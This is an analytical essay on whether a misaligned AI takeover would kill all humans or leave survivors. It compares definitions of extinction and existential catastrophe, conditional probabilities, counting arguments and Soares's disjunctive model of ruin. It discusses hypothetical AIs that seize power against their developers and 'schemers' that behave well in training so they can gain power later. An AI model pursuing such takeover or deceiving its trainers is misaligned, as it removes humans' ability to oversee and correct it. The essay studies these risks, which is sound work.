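# Would a misaligned advanced AI cause human extinction, or leave survivors?

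## What counts as extinction, survival and existential catastrophe

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain effectively all power over the world, against human wishes. A number of philosophers and AI researchers now treat it as a practical risk, but they disagree about what would happen afterwards. Some expect every human to die, while others expect some people, perhaps most, to live on under systems they can no longer overrule. They disagree partly about facts, such as what goals the systems would have and how much leaving people alone would hinder those goals. Much of the disagreement also arises because "doom", "survival" and even "extinction" have no agreed meaning.

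A misaligned AI pursues goals seriously at odds with what its developers intended. Misalignment concerns a system's goals, not its ability. Suppose a firm trains a system to keep its customers happy, but the system ends up pursuing high satisfaction scores regardless of what happens to the customers. The system may accurately represent what the firm meant and be very good at its work. While it is weak, the firm can correct it or switch it off. A takeover requires one or many misaligned systems that nobody can switch off.

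In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt counts an event as an AI takeover only if the AIs seize power, go egregiously against their developer's intentions, and answer to no other human group. This excludes a dictator who takes over the world with obedient AIs. It also excludes cases where people sell power to AIs in deals that the AIs largely honour, and worlds where digital descendants of humans, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable share of the power.

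### The range of outcomes

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish four grades of disaster, looking a few thousand years ahead. Extinction is the complete elimination of human life. Near-extinction is a drastic fall in the human population that lasts for thousands of years. In a loss of autonomy, people are alive, but AI systems dominate them so thoroughly that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. In a mere loss of control, AI systems hold political power but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. If none of the four happens, humans still decide humanity's future.

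The three philosophers count extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy as the destruction of humanity, but they treat mere loss of control as something humanity survives. They add that readers may substitute other terms, and that a stricter notion of doom will have a lower probability. Their definition also covers a broad range of causes. If terrorists use a powerful AI to kill everyone, that counts as destruction by AI, even though no AI has taken over anything. The probability they call "P(doom)" is therefore not directly comparable to the probability that a misaligned AI kills everyone.

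Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the idea, defined an existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002) as one whose outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) sorts the catastrophes into a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world whose civilisation is permanently stuck in a terrible form. In a Future of Life Institute interview about the book, also titled *The Precipice* (2020), Ord described humanity's potential as the set of all the futures that people could still bring about, some of them lasting billions of years and reaching many other worlds. Extinction shrinks that set to a single future without human choices, while an inescapable dystopia shrinks it to a few bad futures in which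 people are still alive.

An existential catastrophe need not involve extinction. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives the example of a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level, after which advanced civilisation never returns. Another example is a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently, so that most future people have bad lives.

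Extinction need not be an existential catastrophe either. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, and Greaves points out that extinction as late as physics allows is not a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions. Only premature extinction can qualify. She also argues that the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by another kind of being, even an artificial one, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors had the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. Even replacement by non-sentient AI might not be a catastrophe if the AI went on to create large numbers of beings whose lives went well. In a passage that Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes, Ord similarly asks readers to take "humanity" as including any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to, though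 he would not count a successor of very little value.

Existential catastrophe is partly a moral concept, whereas extinction is mostly a descriptive one. Two people could agree on everything that happened, including the death of the last human, and still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe, because they disagree about the worth of the machines that came after.

The word "permanently" is also hard to apply if an AI takes over but people retain a slight chance of one day getting free. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) discuss the parallel case of a totalitarian regime. It would be odd to deny that such a regime is an existential catastrophe, but also odd to call it one if humanity later escapes and recovers. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the *expected* value of the future,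 meaning the total value of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. On that definition, the takeover is a catastrophe as soon as it happens. If the AI later removes the last hope of escape, for instance by killing everyone, that is a second catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also advise writers to say "extinction risk" when they mean extinction, since everyone understands the term.

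| Outcome | Condition of people | Destruction, for Cappelen and colleagues? | Existential catastrophe, in Ord's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody is alive | Yes | Yes, unless it comes very late or worthy successors carry on |
| Near-extinction | A drastically smaller population for thousands of years | Yes | Yes, if humanity never recovers |
| Loss of autonomy | Alive, without meaningful choices | Yes | Yes, if permanent |
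| Loss of control | Ruled by AI, perhaps free in private life | No | Yes, if permanent and if it closes off most of what humanity could have become |
| Human control | People decide humanity's future | No | Not through AI takeover, though a human tyranny could be one |

The vocabularies differ on the row for loss of control. An AI government that nobody can remove might cure diseases, let people raise their families as they please, and forbid them ever to leave the solar system. Cappelen and colleagues would say that humanity had survived, but someone who measures the loss against Ord's billions of years could call the same world an existential catastrophe. A more neutral name for this kind of outcome is "permanent disempowerment", in which people live on but have lost, for good, the ability to decide humanity's future. The term covers permanent loss of either autonomy or control.

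It also explains why Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover is less likely to cause extinction than to leave survivors, does not think the question matters much for what people should do now. Survivors would still be powerless, and the long-run future would probably still be much worse than it could have been.

### Three probabilities that people confuse

"How likely is extinction?" can mean at least three things. It can mean the probability of extinction given that a misaligned AI has taken over. It can mean the probability given only that somebody has built a misaligned advanced AI, which might fail to take over, or never try. Or it can mean the overall probability, which also allows for the chance that nobody ever builds such a system. If AI causes extinction only by way of a takeover, the three are linked by multiplication:

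P(extinction) = P(misaligned AI) × P(takeover, given misaligned AI) × P(extinction, given takeover)

The simplification leaves out failed attempts that kill everyone anyway, for example with an engineered disease, and causes of extinction other than misaligned AI.

The probability of extinction can vary widely depending on what is assumed, as an example with invented numbers shows. In 400 of 1,000 possible futures, somebody builds a misaligned advanced AI. It takes over in 200 of those, and everyone dies in 140 of those 200. The probability of extinction is then 70% given takeover (140 in 200), 35% given only that the misaligned AI exists (140 in 400), and 14% overall (140 in 1,000). Extinction is more likely than survival only if takeover is assumed.

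One person can hold all three of these beliefs without contradiction, but if one person quoted the 70% and another the 35%, they would seem to disagree. In 60 of the same futures, people live on under AI rule. Anyone who counts permanent AI rule as an existential catastrophe will put the overall probability of such a catastrophe at 20% (again leaving out worthy successors), while accepting every figure above.

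Real forecasts move in the same way. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate prediction on shorter-term questions. Hadshar, reporting the AI results with the institute, compares participants' answers before and after they were told to assume that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can cheaply replace human labour) would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered the follow-up survey, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%.

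The condition may not account for all of the rise. The original question covered only extinction caused by AI, whereas the follow-up, as worded, covered human extinction without specifying a cause. Neither figure is a probability of extinction given takeover, since general AI might be well aligned, or misaligned and contained. Extending the deadline from 2100 to 2200 raised the superforecasters' conditional median again, to 3%.

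### Hard cases

The phrase "the death of every human being" leaves open who counts as human, what counts as death, and what period to consider.

Suppose an AI destroys life on Earth but keeps a thousand people in a space station, where their descendants live indefinitely. This is not literally extinction, and Greenblatt, whose rule requires every human to be dead, would not count it. It would count under the tournament's question about AI, which defined extinction as any fall of the world population below 5,000. Cappelen and colleagues would call it near-extinction, which they class as destruction.

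Other surveys use a much lower threshold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel considered a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. That definition includes an epidemic that kills a billion people and leaves humans in charge, but excludes a takeover that kills no one. The threshold makes a large difference even among the same forecasters. The 2022 tournament's AI experts gave a median probability of 12% that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and 3% that it would reduce the population below 5,000 by that date.

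Uploading is harder to classify. It means scanning a person's brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. Nobody can do this today, but a very advanced AI might be able to, and it would need fewer resources to run people as software than to keep their bodies alive. Greenblatt counts uploaded people as survivors if they agree to the procedure or would be content with it on reflection, and as dead if they would reject it on reflection. By this rule, an AI could upload eight billion willing people and take the Earth apart for materials without causing extinction.

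The tournament instead used a biological test for its question about the year in which humans will die out. According to Williams, it defined humans as biological creatures who descend by live births from the people of 2022, or could have fertile offspring with them, or would be considered members of the genus *Homo* by at least half of a panel of biology professors. Uploads are not biological creatures, so the eight billion volunteers would count as extinct.

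Conversely, Greenblatt's rules can count an outcome as extinction even if every human is biologically alive and healthy. He considers a person dead if something changes them, without informed consent, into someone extremely different. His example is an AI that rewires every brain to approve highly of it.

Definitions of extinction also differ in the time period they cover. Suppose an AI leaves 50,000 people on a reserve, and the last of their descendants dies 400 years after the takeover. Greenblatt counts these people as survivors, because his definition requires that extinction happen within 300 years of the takeover and that the takeover cause it. Cappelen and colleagues use a horizon of a few thousand years, so the same case counts as extinction under their definition.

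The cause of an extinction may also be disputed. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a regime that rules the Earth for thousands of years until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and kills everyone. The eruption ends human life, but the worst of the damage was done when the regime became inescapable, since some disaster was bound to kill everyone eventually. People in a reserve under an indifferent AI would be in much the same position. Greenblatt makes another exception, for people who make an informed decision to cease existing when they could have continued. If the people in the reserve stopped having children, someone would have to judge how informed and free that decision was.

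These choices can change an estimate substantially. Greenblatt puts the probability of extinction given takeover at about 25%, or 250 in a thousand takeovers. Suppose, with invented figures for the rest, that in 20 of those 250 the people counted as dead are living bodies with rewired minds. Suppose also that the other 750 include 100 takeovers in which humanity continues only as willing uploads, and 50 in which a remnant dies out after the 300-year limit but within two thousand years. Using a biological definition of humans and a two-thousand-year horizon would remove the 20 and add the 150, for a total of 380. The probability of extinction would rise from 25% to 38% without any change in what people expect an AI to do.

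## Counting possible goals and outcomes

Greenblatt's 25% estimate implies that three in four AI takeovers would leave survivors. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute say survival is far less likely. Part of their case looks like a counting argument, which holds that an outcome is likely because most of the possibilities lead to it. They argue that an advanced AI could want any of a vast range of things, and hardly any of them require living humans, so the AI will probably want something that ends in everyone's death.

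Some people who argue this way count the goals an AI might have. Others count end states of the world, and note that machines could run in many climates and atmospheres that would kill a human. Still others list causes of death, such as plague, famine and war, and compare this long list with the short list of reasons an AI might have to spare people.

The argument that counts possible end states is the easiest to dismiss. *Counting Arguments and AI*, by Gyges, compares counting arguments about AI with a creationist argument that working proteins must have had a designer because only a minute fraction of possible amino-acid sequences do anything useful. Working proteins exist because evolution does not draw sequences at random, and nothing draws the future state of the Earth at random either. People already exist, and an AI that left the planet alone would leave them alive. Something would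 have to cause their extinction, and whether an AI would do so depends largely on its goals.

### The argument from goals

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a popular book full of parables, and *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of it, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never lay out their premises cleanly. Any list is therefore a reconstruction. The book's online supplement and some older writings suggest this one:

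1. A highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal.
2. Training an AI to behave well does not settle which goal it acquires, because many goals produce good behaviour in training.
3. Very few of those goals include what people care about.
4. For almost any other goal, the best achievable world contains no living people.
5. An AI that has taken over can bring about the world that best serves its goals.

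If all five are true, most of the goals an AI might have lead to extinction once it is in charge.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that intelligence can accompany almost any goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictures intelligence and final goals (the things an agent wants for their own sake) as two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at more or less every point. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A machine could have any amount of that skill and want only to count the grains of sand on a particular island. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the thesis in *Orthogonality*, part of the supplement. A clever mind, they write, could work out how to make tiny titanium cubes if somebody paid it enough. Another possible mind could act directly on the same calculations and make the cubes for no further reason. It might pass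 a written exam in ethics, but its answers would not influence what it did.

Some philosophers doubt that the thesis holds for the kind of intelligence that would make an AI dangerous. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, discuss an objection by Müller and Cannon, who think a dangerous AI would need a richer general intelligence, including the ability to reflect on its goals and revise them. In their view, such a system would seek ethical coherence and might drop an arbitrary goal. Bales and his co-authors reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way, and that it is hard to see why machines should be different.

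Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, it only describes which goals an AI could have and gives no information about which goals real AIs will have. Bostrom notes that it concerns logical possibility and does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligent agent some chosen goal. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it does not establish how hard any particular goal is to instil. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* says that the space of possible designs contains both AIs that make paperclips and nice AIs. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns against concluding that an unfriendly AI is likely because one is possible, a mistake that the language of the founding papers makes easy.

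The premise about training is meant to fill some of that gap. In another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and most likely it would acquire a jumble of preferences that happen to produce a red barn when combined. If the AI were in a different situation, or became much smarter, the same jumble could produce something else. Their precedent is human evolution, which selected our ancestors for reproduction but produced people who mostly have little interest in sperm banks.

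The third premise comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argues that human value has many parts, and that losing one can ruin the whole. For example, a mind with every human value except boredom, the dislike of repetition, might replay one excellent experience forever. He concludes that a future whose rulers have not inherited human values in detail will contain almost nothing of worth.

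Yudkowsky's fragility thesis is about the worth of the future, and it does not by itself predict that anyone dies. If an AI kept eight billion people alive but had them relive the same pleasant afternoon forever, that would fully confirm the thesis. The thesis supports the claim that a takeover would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense. Predicting extinction also requires assuming that people would obstruct the AI's goals.

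Many people accept some version of that premise. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a blog post in which Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, remarked that most goals could make use of resources that humans are using. The fullest defence is in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, where Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that loved symmetry would not keep humans for their symmetrical bodies, because the atoms in a human body could form far more symmetrical objects. If the AI insisted on symmetrical humans, it could clone the most symmetrical one. If it wanted as many of them as possible, it would keep them using as few resources as possible, much as egg producers keep hens. They think the same argument applies to an AI that values "truth" or "beauty", although those goals sound nicer.

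Only the first step of this example is about extinction. Humans whom an AI clones or farms are still alive, though Cappelen and colleagues would say they had lost their autonomy. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that happy, healthy and free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. That is much easier to defend than the claim that no people would remain.

The premise also covers only AIs that give people no weight. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that an AI would have to care about people at least a little to keep them alive and well. They think even that much care is unlikely, and their introduction to the relevant chapter's resources lists this as a central point, alongside the one about efficiency. So the argument from goals depends on how often training would produce an AI whose many preferences include a faint one for human survival. Pointing out how many single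 goals would give an AI no use for humans does not answer that question, especially if, as they expect, real AIs will have a jumble of preferences.

The word "misaligned" also covers a wide range of goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned. An argument for catastrophe requires a far more drastic misalignment, such as an AI that cares much too little about avoiding humanity's disempowerment, or one that wants something else so strongly that it outweighs everything people stand to lose. If we assume a takeover, we rule out most of the green tea cases, because an AI that has seized the world has shown that it could accept disempowering everyone, though not that it would accept killing them.

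Bales and colleagues advise focusing on the goals that future systems will actually have, which human intentions, training data and technical limits all constrain. They give the same advice to critics, some of whom also assume that an AI's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. They add that if anyone has strong reasons to think AI goals will be essentially arbitrary, those reasons should be stated more clearly than they have been so far.

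### Counting causes of death

A list of ways to die can look like a more concrete basis for an estimate. The most orderly list comes from Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. Omnicide, as they use the word, is an event that kills all or almost all humans. They ask whether an intention to kill lay behind it and, if so, who had the intention. This gives five categories:

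| Category | Their illustration |
|---|---|
| Nobody intends to kill | Robots take over work and politics, solar panels replace farmland, and people starve |
| States intend it | Automated drone fleets answer each border violation with a larger one until the war is global |
| Institutions intend it | A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its staff |
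| Individuals intend it | Simulated atrocities become a popular pastime, and a few people set out to commit a real one with AI help |
| An AI intends it | The AI itself is the source of the intention to kill |

Every omnicide falls into at least one of the five categories, and putting each in the earliest category that fits removes the overlaps. Critch and Tsimerman remark that humanity must prevent all five kinds to survive, which they rightly call a tautology.

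To live through next year, a person must avoid death by lightning, by shark and by heart disease. That is a tautology too, and heart disease is still vastly more dangerous than sharks. If the five categories do not overlap, the probability of omnicide is the sum of their probabilities:

P(omnicide) = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅

Each category's probability could be 10%, or one in a million. Dividing the drone war into a war over Asia and a war over Europe would make six categories without changing the total probability. Critch and Tsimerman do not claim otherwise. They wrote the scenarios for people who hear warnings of extinction and ask "But how?", and they present them as possibilities humanity can avoid.

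The list also covers more than what happens after an AI takeover. In three of the five categories, humans do the killing. Even the starvation story is a doubtful case of takeover by misaligned AI, since the robots gain power through jobs, legal rights and elections, and it is not clear that any AI went against its developer's intentions.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also trace several pathways to catastrophe but decline to put a probability on extinction. They treat each pathway as a chain that runs from an initial failure, through its spread and failed attempts to stop it, to the loss of any chance of recovery. Each link needs its own argument, and evidence for one is not evidence for the rest. People live in widely scattered places and different circumstances, so showing how a disaster could start does not show how it would reach everyone. A long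 list of ways a disaster could start is therefore weak evidence that one would cause extinction.

### From a number to a probability

The step from "most possibilities" to "probably" usually relies on the principle of indifference, under which someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another should give them all the same probability. This works for a die, where there are six faces and no reason to favour any, so each has a one in six chance. But the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities, and someone who has no reason to favour any possibility may also have no reason to choose one division over another.

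A classic demonstration is Bertrand's paradox, which *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) applies to predictions about AI. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle. If someone draws a chord (a straight line across the circle) at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- Pick the two ends of the chord at random on the circumference. With one end at a corner of the triangle, the chord is longer than a side if its other end falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circumference, so the probability is 1/3.
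- Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
- Pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint lies within a smaller circle of half the radius. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

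Each method spreads the probability evenly, but over something different. The question has no answer until someone specifies how the chord is drawn.

The same thing happens with routes to extinction. Suppose someone lists three things an AI might do after a takeover that would kill everyone: exterminate people as a threat, ruin the climate with its industry, or take the land and energy people need for food. The one alternative is that it lets people live. Someone who treats all four as equally likely would put the probability of extinction at 75%.

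But "it lets people live" is a much coarser description than the other three. The AI might spare people because it cares about them slightly, because someone else offers it something in return, because rival AIs restrain it, or because it moves its industry into space and doesn't need the Earth. Counting these separately gives three routes to extinction and four to survival, which lowers the probability of extinction to 3/7, or about 43%. Dividing extermination into twenty different engineered diseases would then give 22 routes to extinction against four and raise the probability to 85%, though neither change reflects any new evidence about AI.

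If survival has a 40% chance, the chances of its four versions add up to 40%, and dividing it into more versions would not change that total. The calculation needs a measure, which is a rule that gives each region of the space of possibilities a weight. Counting amounts to choosing a measure that gives every item on the list the same weight.

The philosopher Michael Huemer has tried to defend a restricted form of the principle of indifference. He would apply it only to the more fundamental of two variables, the one that explains the other. An AI's goals help to explain how people die, so on his view one should assign equal probabilities to the possible goals and derive the probabilities of the different causes of death from those. This would rule out counting causes of death. It also seems to weigh against counting goals, because an AI's training explains its goals.

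### What training produces

Belrose and Pope (2024) attacked this whole style of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a post on the AI Optimists blog. They were responding most directly to an argument about "schemers", AIs that behave well in training so as to gain power later. Carlsmith (2023) had argued in *Scheming AIs* that an honest AI needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because scoring well would be a means to it. Carlsmith concluded that there are "more" schemers, but conceded in a footnote that the space of goals seems infinite and calls for a measure rather than a count.

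Belrose and Pope replied with a parody, which argues that training should nearly always produce a neural network that overfits, meaning that it memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. A network must follow a fairly specific rule to do well on new examples, while an overfitting network can do anything outside its training data, so there are "more" overfitting networks.

They gave figures for a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every pair is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, which has about 430 million digits. The network was trained on 992 examples. Fixing the answers to those shortens that number by only about 4,000 digits, and the network learns to add even though practically all of the remaining assignments give wrong answers for nearly every other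 pair.

Networks generalize well even though they can overfit. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on unseen data. These networks were almost perfect on the training data and close to chance on new data, and their settings were often very close to those of good networks. Ordinary training avoided them and reached 98.5% accuracy on new data. Belrose and Pope concluded that the number of bad networks does not show how often training finds one, and put the chance of schemers emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

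The parody is effective against a bare count of possible behaviours. The best reply accepts this and counts parameter settings instead. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Many settings can produce the same behaviour, and simple behaviours tend to correspond to many more settings than complicated ones. Counting settings therefore favours the simple rule for addition over a complicated table of wrong answers, and correctly predicts that networks generalise.

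One commenter on the essay said that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. In an invented example, computer programs are 100 bits long. If specifying one goal takes 20 bits, the other 80 can vary freely, so 2⁸⁰ programs have that goal. If another goal takes 60 bits, only 2⁴⁰ programs have it. Counting programs therefore gives the simpler goal about a trillion times the weight.

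It is less clear which goals this would favour. The same participant thought the simplest possible goal would be something like maximising blackness, which is about as misaligned as a goal can be. He also thought goals differ from addition, because a network with the wrong rule for sums makes mistakes that training corrects. A capable schemer gives the right answers because doing so serves whatever it wants, so selecting for good performance would not eliminate any goal. This reply assumes the AI is already a competent deceiver, and he granted that without that assumption counting provides negligible evidence of doom.

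Belrose and Pope object to the appeal to simplicity because what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe things. If a good language is one that gives likely hypotheses short descriptions, then "simple" is another word for "likely", and asking which goals strike people as simple doesn't show which are likely. They prefer to look at what training does. Another participant cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an AI learned to play a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to run right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem, although countless stranger rules would have fitted the new examples equally well.

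Defenders of the pessimistic view also make the bolder claim that friendly goals get a tiny share of the weight on every reasonable measure, so the choice of measure hardly matters. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* treats this as a counting argument about counting arguments, since "almost every measure" assumes some way of weighing the measures. In the discussion that followed, its author drew a comparison with biology. Among all the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet actual clever animals very often have legs, because the process that made them clever also favoured legs. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to build a training process that favours sparing people in the same way. Unlike Belrose and Pope, this author thinks that a counting argument provides some evidence, but less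 the further its list of possibilities is from how developers actually build the systems.

That seems about right, but the dispute bears only indirectly on whether a takeover would lead to extinction. Evidence that training usually generalises as developers hope is a reason to expect fewer misaligned AIs, and so fewer takeovers. Once a misaligned AI has taken over, training has already gone wrong, and the question is how it tends to go wrong. It might produce an AI with distorted versions of human concerns, or one with no trace of them. Thorstad leans towards expecting smaller errors in capable systems. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it refused to give everyone tumours for research. The refusal shows that the model understood the moral objection, but a system that understood it without caring about it could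 have given the same answer.

### Half of humanity as a narrow target

One critic of Greenblatt's estimate expects a hostile superintelligence to kill either relatively few people or practically everyone, because only a narrow range of conditions would kill about half of humanity. The critic compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody. Of those that kill anyone, roughly half kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill a share such as 35% or 50%. An aircraft can hit the ground at many speeds and angles, but only a small fraction of those combinations would kill about half the passengers.

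On this view, superintelligent AI is similar. With many combinations of ability and intention, the AI is too constrained or too well disposed to kill many people. With many others, it could kill humanity several times over, and few combinations fall in between. Destructive power can also grow quickly through this middle range. Within a few decades of Hiroshima, countries that had once been unable to destroy a single city centre at once could destroy tens of thousands.

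The claim about airliners rests on records of real crashes, not on a count of possible combinations of speed and angle. How pilots fly and how aircraft fail determine how often each combination occurs. There are no records of AI takeovers, so "a thin sliver" still depends on an assumption about how to weight the possibilities.

The argument has some support that does not depend on the measure. Defences often hold up to a point and then collapse. Hospitals keep deaths down in an epidemic until they run out of capacity, and an army can protect civilians until it loses. If the death toll climbs from almost nobody to almost everybody over a small range of AI ability, then most ways of spreading probability over ability will give little of it to the death tolls in between. The exception is a measure that concentrates probability in that small range, and there is one reason to expect some concentration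 there. An AI that wanted only to end human resistance could stop killing when the resistance ended.

How we spread probability over an AI's possible levels of destructive ability can greatly change the probability of extinction, even if an intermediate death toll stays unlikely. As an invented example, suppose that ability runs from 0 to 1,000, and that the AI kills almost nobody below 1, an intermediate share of humanity between 1 and 2, and everyone above 2. If every equal stretch of the scale is equally likely, the probability of an intermediate death toll is 0.1% and the probability of extinction is 99.8%. Suppose instead that ability starts at 0.001 and that every tenfold increase is equally likely, which might suit something that grows exponentially. The probability of an intermediate death toll rises to about 5%, and the probability of extinction falls to 45%.

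## Does survival need many things to go right, or only one?

Another way to estimate the danger is to divide the future into steps, judge each one, and combine the results. The answer then depends heavily on whether survival needs every step to go right or only one. Survival can be unlikely if it needs ten things to go right, even when each is likely, but if any one of four things is enough, it can be likely even when each is doubtful. Writers on AI risk have described the same future in both ways.

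### A chain that must hold at every link

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares argues that survival needs a long series of successes because ruin is "disjunctive", meaning that any one of many failures is enough to cause it. People had kept taking him to mean the reverse, that AI would destroy humanity only if a long series of unlikely events occurred. He puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI above 90% within our lifetimes.

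His simplified model has three groups of conditions:

- The world has to be in a state where AI can help. There must be some way to use an early AGI (artificial general intelligence) that prevents the world's destruction, and a leading organisation must know of it, accept it and have time to carry it out. That very likely requires one organisation to be years ahead, or all of them to be cautious. Governments must not get in the way.
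- Researchers have to solve technical alignment. They must notice every lethal problem early enough to deal with it, and do much of the work before there is an AGI to study. Developers must make that work central to how they build AGI.
- The leading organisations have to behave well. Under great time pressure, they must tell real solutions from fake ones and notice warning signs. They must also avoid splits and leaks that would spread the technology.

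Soares calls this a toy model. Some conditions can substitute for others. For example, an excellent technical solution might make up for a badly run team. Humanity might also avoid the alignment problem altogether, such as by learning to upload people before anyone builds an AGI, but Soares is pessimistic about the alternatives he knows of.

Rob Bensinger, who helped to edit Soares's post, set out his own case in 2023 in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. He gives ten reasons:

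1. An AI that can do science at a human level will very quickly surpass humans.
2. Almost any plan powerful enough to reach a hugely ambitious technical goal would kill everyone, because it would gather resources and remove threats along the way.
3. Current methods produce AIs that resemble a random plan of this sort more than a plan that humans would devise.
4. Humans differ from such AIs because of complicated machinery in the human brain, and raising an AI like a child would not reproduce it.
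5. Such an AI could well be 5 or 15 years away, and probably not 50 or 150.
6. Nobody knows how to align it, or seems to have a much better idea than ten years earlier.
7. New and complex software usually fails in ways its makers did not expect.
8. As of April 2023, neither AI researchers nor the wider world took the problem seriously.
9. Developers cannot see clearly what happens inside these systems, and can mostly shape only their outward behaviour.
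10. Some abilities that a safe project would seem to need, such as checking what an AI is thinking about, are far out of reach.

Bensinger says the risk can be high without all ten being true. He also concedes that the argument's form proves little by itself, because NASA's rocket launches usually succeed even though many things have to go right at once. A rocket with 1,000 vital parts, each 99.999% reliable, would work 99% of the time. So the length of Soares's list matters less than his reasons for doubting the items on it.

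### Conditions that succeed or fail together

Soares expected readers to object that his conditions are correlated, so it would be wrong to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. He agrees that they are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competent humanity is. If people can solve one of these problems, they are more likely to be able to solve the rest.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose survival requires ten conditions. There is a 30% chance that humanity will handle AI competently, in which case each condition has a 95% chance of holding. Otherwise each has a 50% chance. The probability of survival is

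0.3 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.7 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

or about 18%. Now suppose someone looks at the conditions one at a time. Each has an average chance of 63.5% (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5), and multiplying ten of these together gives about 1%. Ignoring the correlation makes survival look about seventeen times less likely than it is.

Multiplying the probabilities as if the conditions were independent gives too low a result, because each success is evidence that humanity is competent and so raises the probability of the next. The first condition has a 63.5% chance of holding. If it holds, the second has a 70% chance. After five successes the sixth has a 91% chance, and after nine the tenth has a 95% chance. Multiplying all ten of these conditional probabilities gives the correct answer, 18%.

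Soares is right that a longer list of problems lowers the chance of survival far less than it seems to. With twenty conditions in the example, the chance is 11%, whereas treating them as independent would give about 0.01%. But he slightly overstates the point when he argues that listing more problems can never push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. The 11% is well below the 30% chance of a competent world, because even competent people sometimes fail.

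Nearly all of the 18% comes from the competent world, since the chance of survival in the other world is only about 0.1%. The estimate therefore depends mostly on a judgement about competence, as Soares acknowledges. He says the one development that could defeat his argument is humanity becoming much more competent about AI than about everything else. He doubts this will happen, and cites the American government's response to COVID, which he says included banning private tests and confiscating protective equipment that states had bought. If the chance of a competent world in the example is 10% instead of 30%, the chance of survival falls to 6%, which is in line with his own view.

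Soares was also answering a charge of inconsistency, since his side had long criticised others for multiplying probabilities. In *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky discusses the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. When Trump had passed four, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

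Yudkowsky blames three habits for such errors. When people judge the later stages, they don't update enough on the assumption that the early ones succeeded. They forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely.

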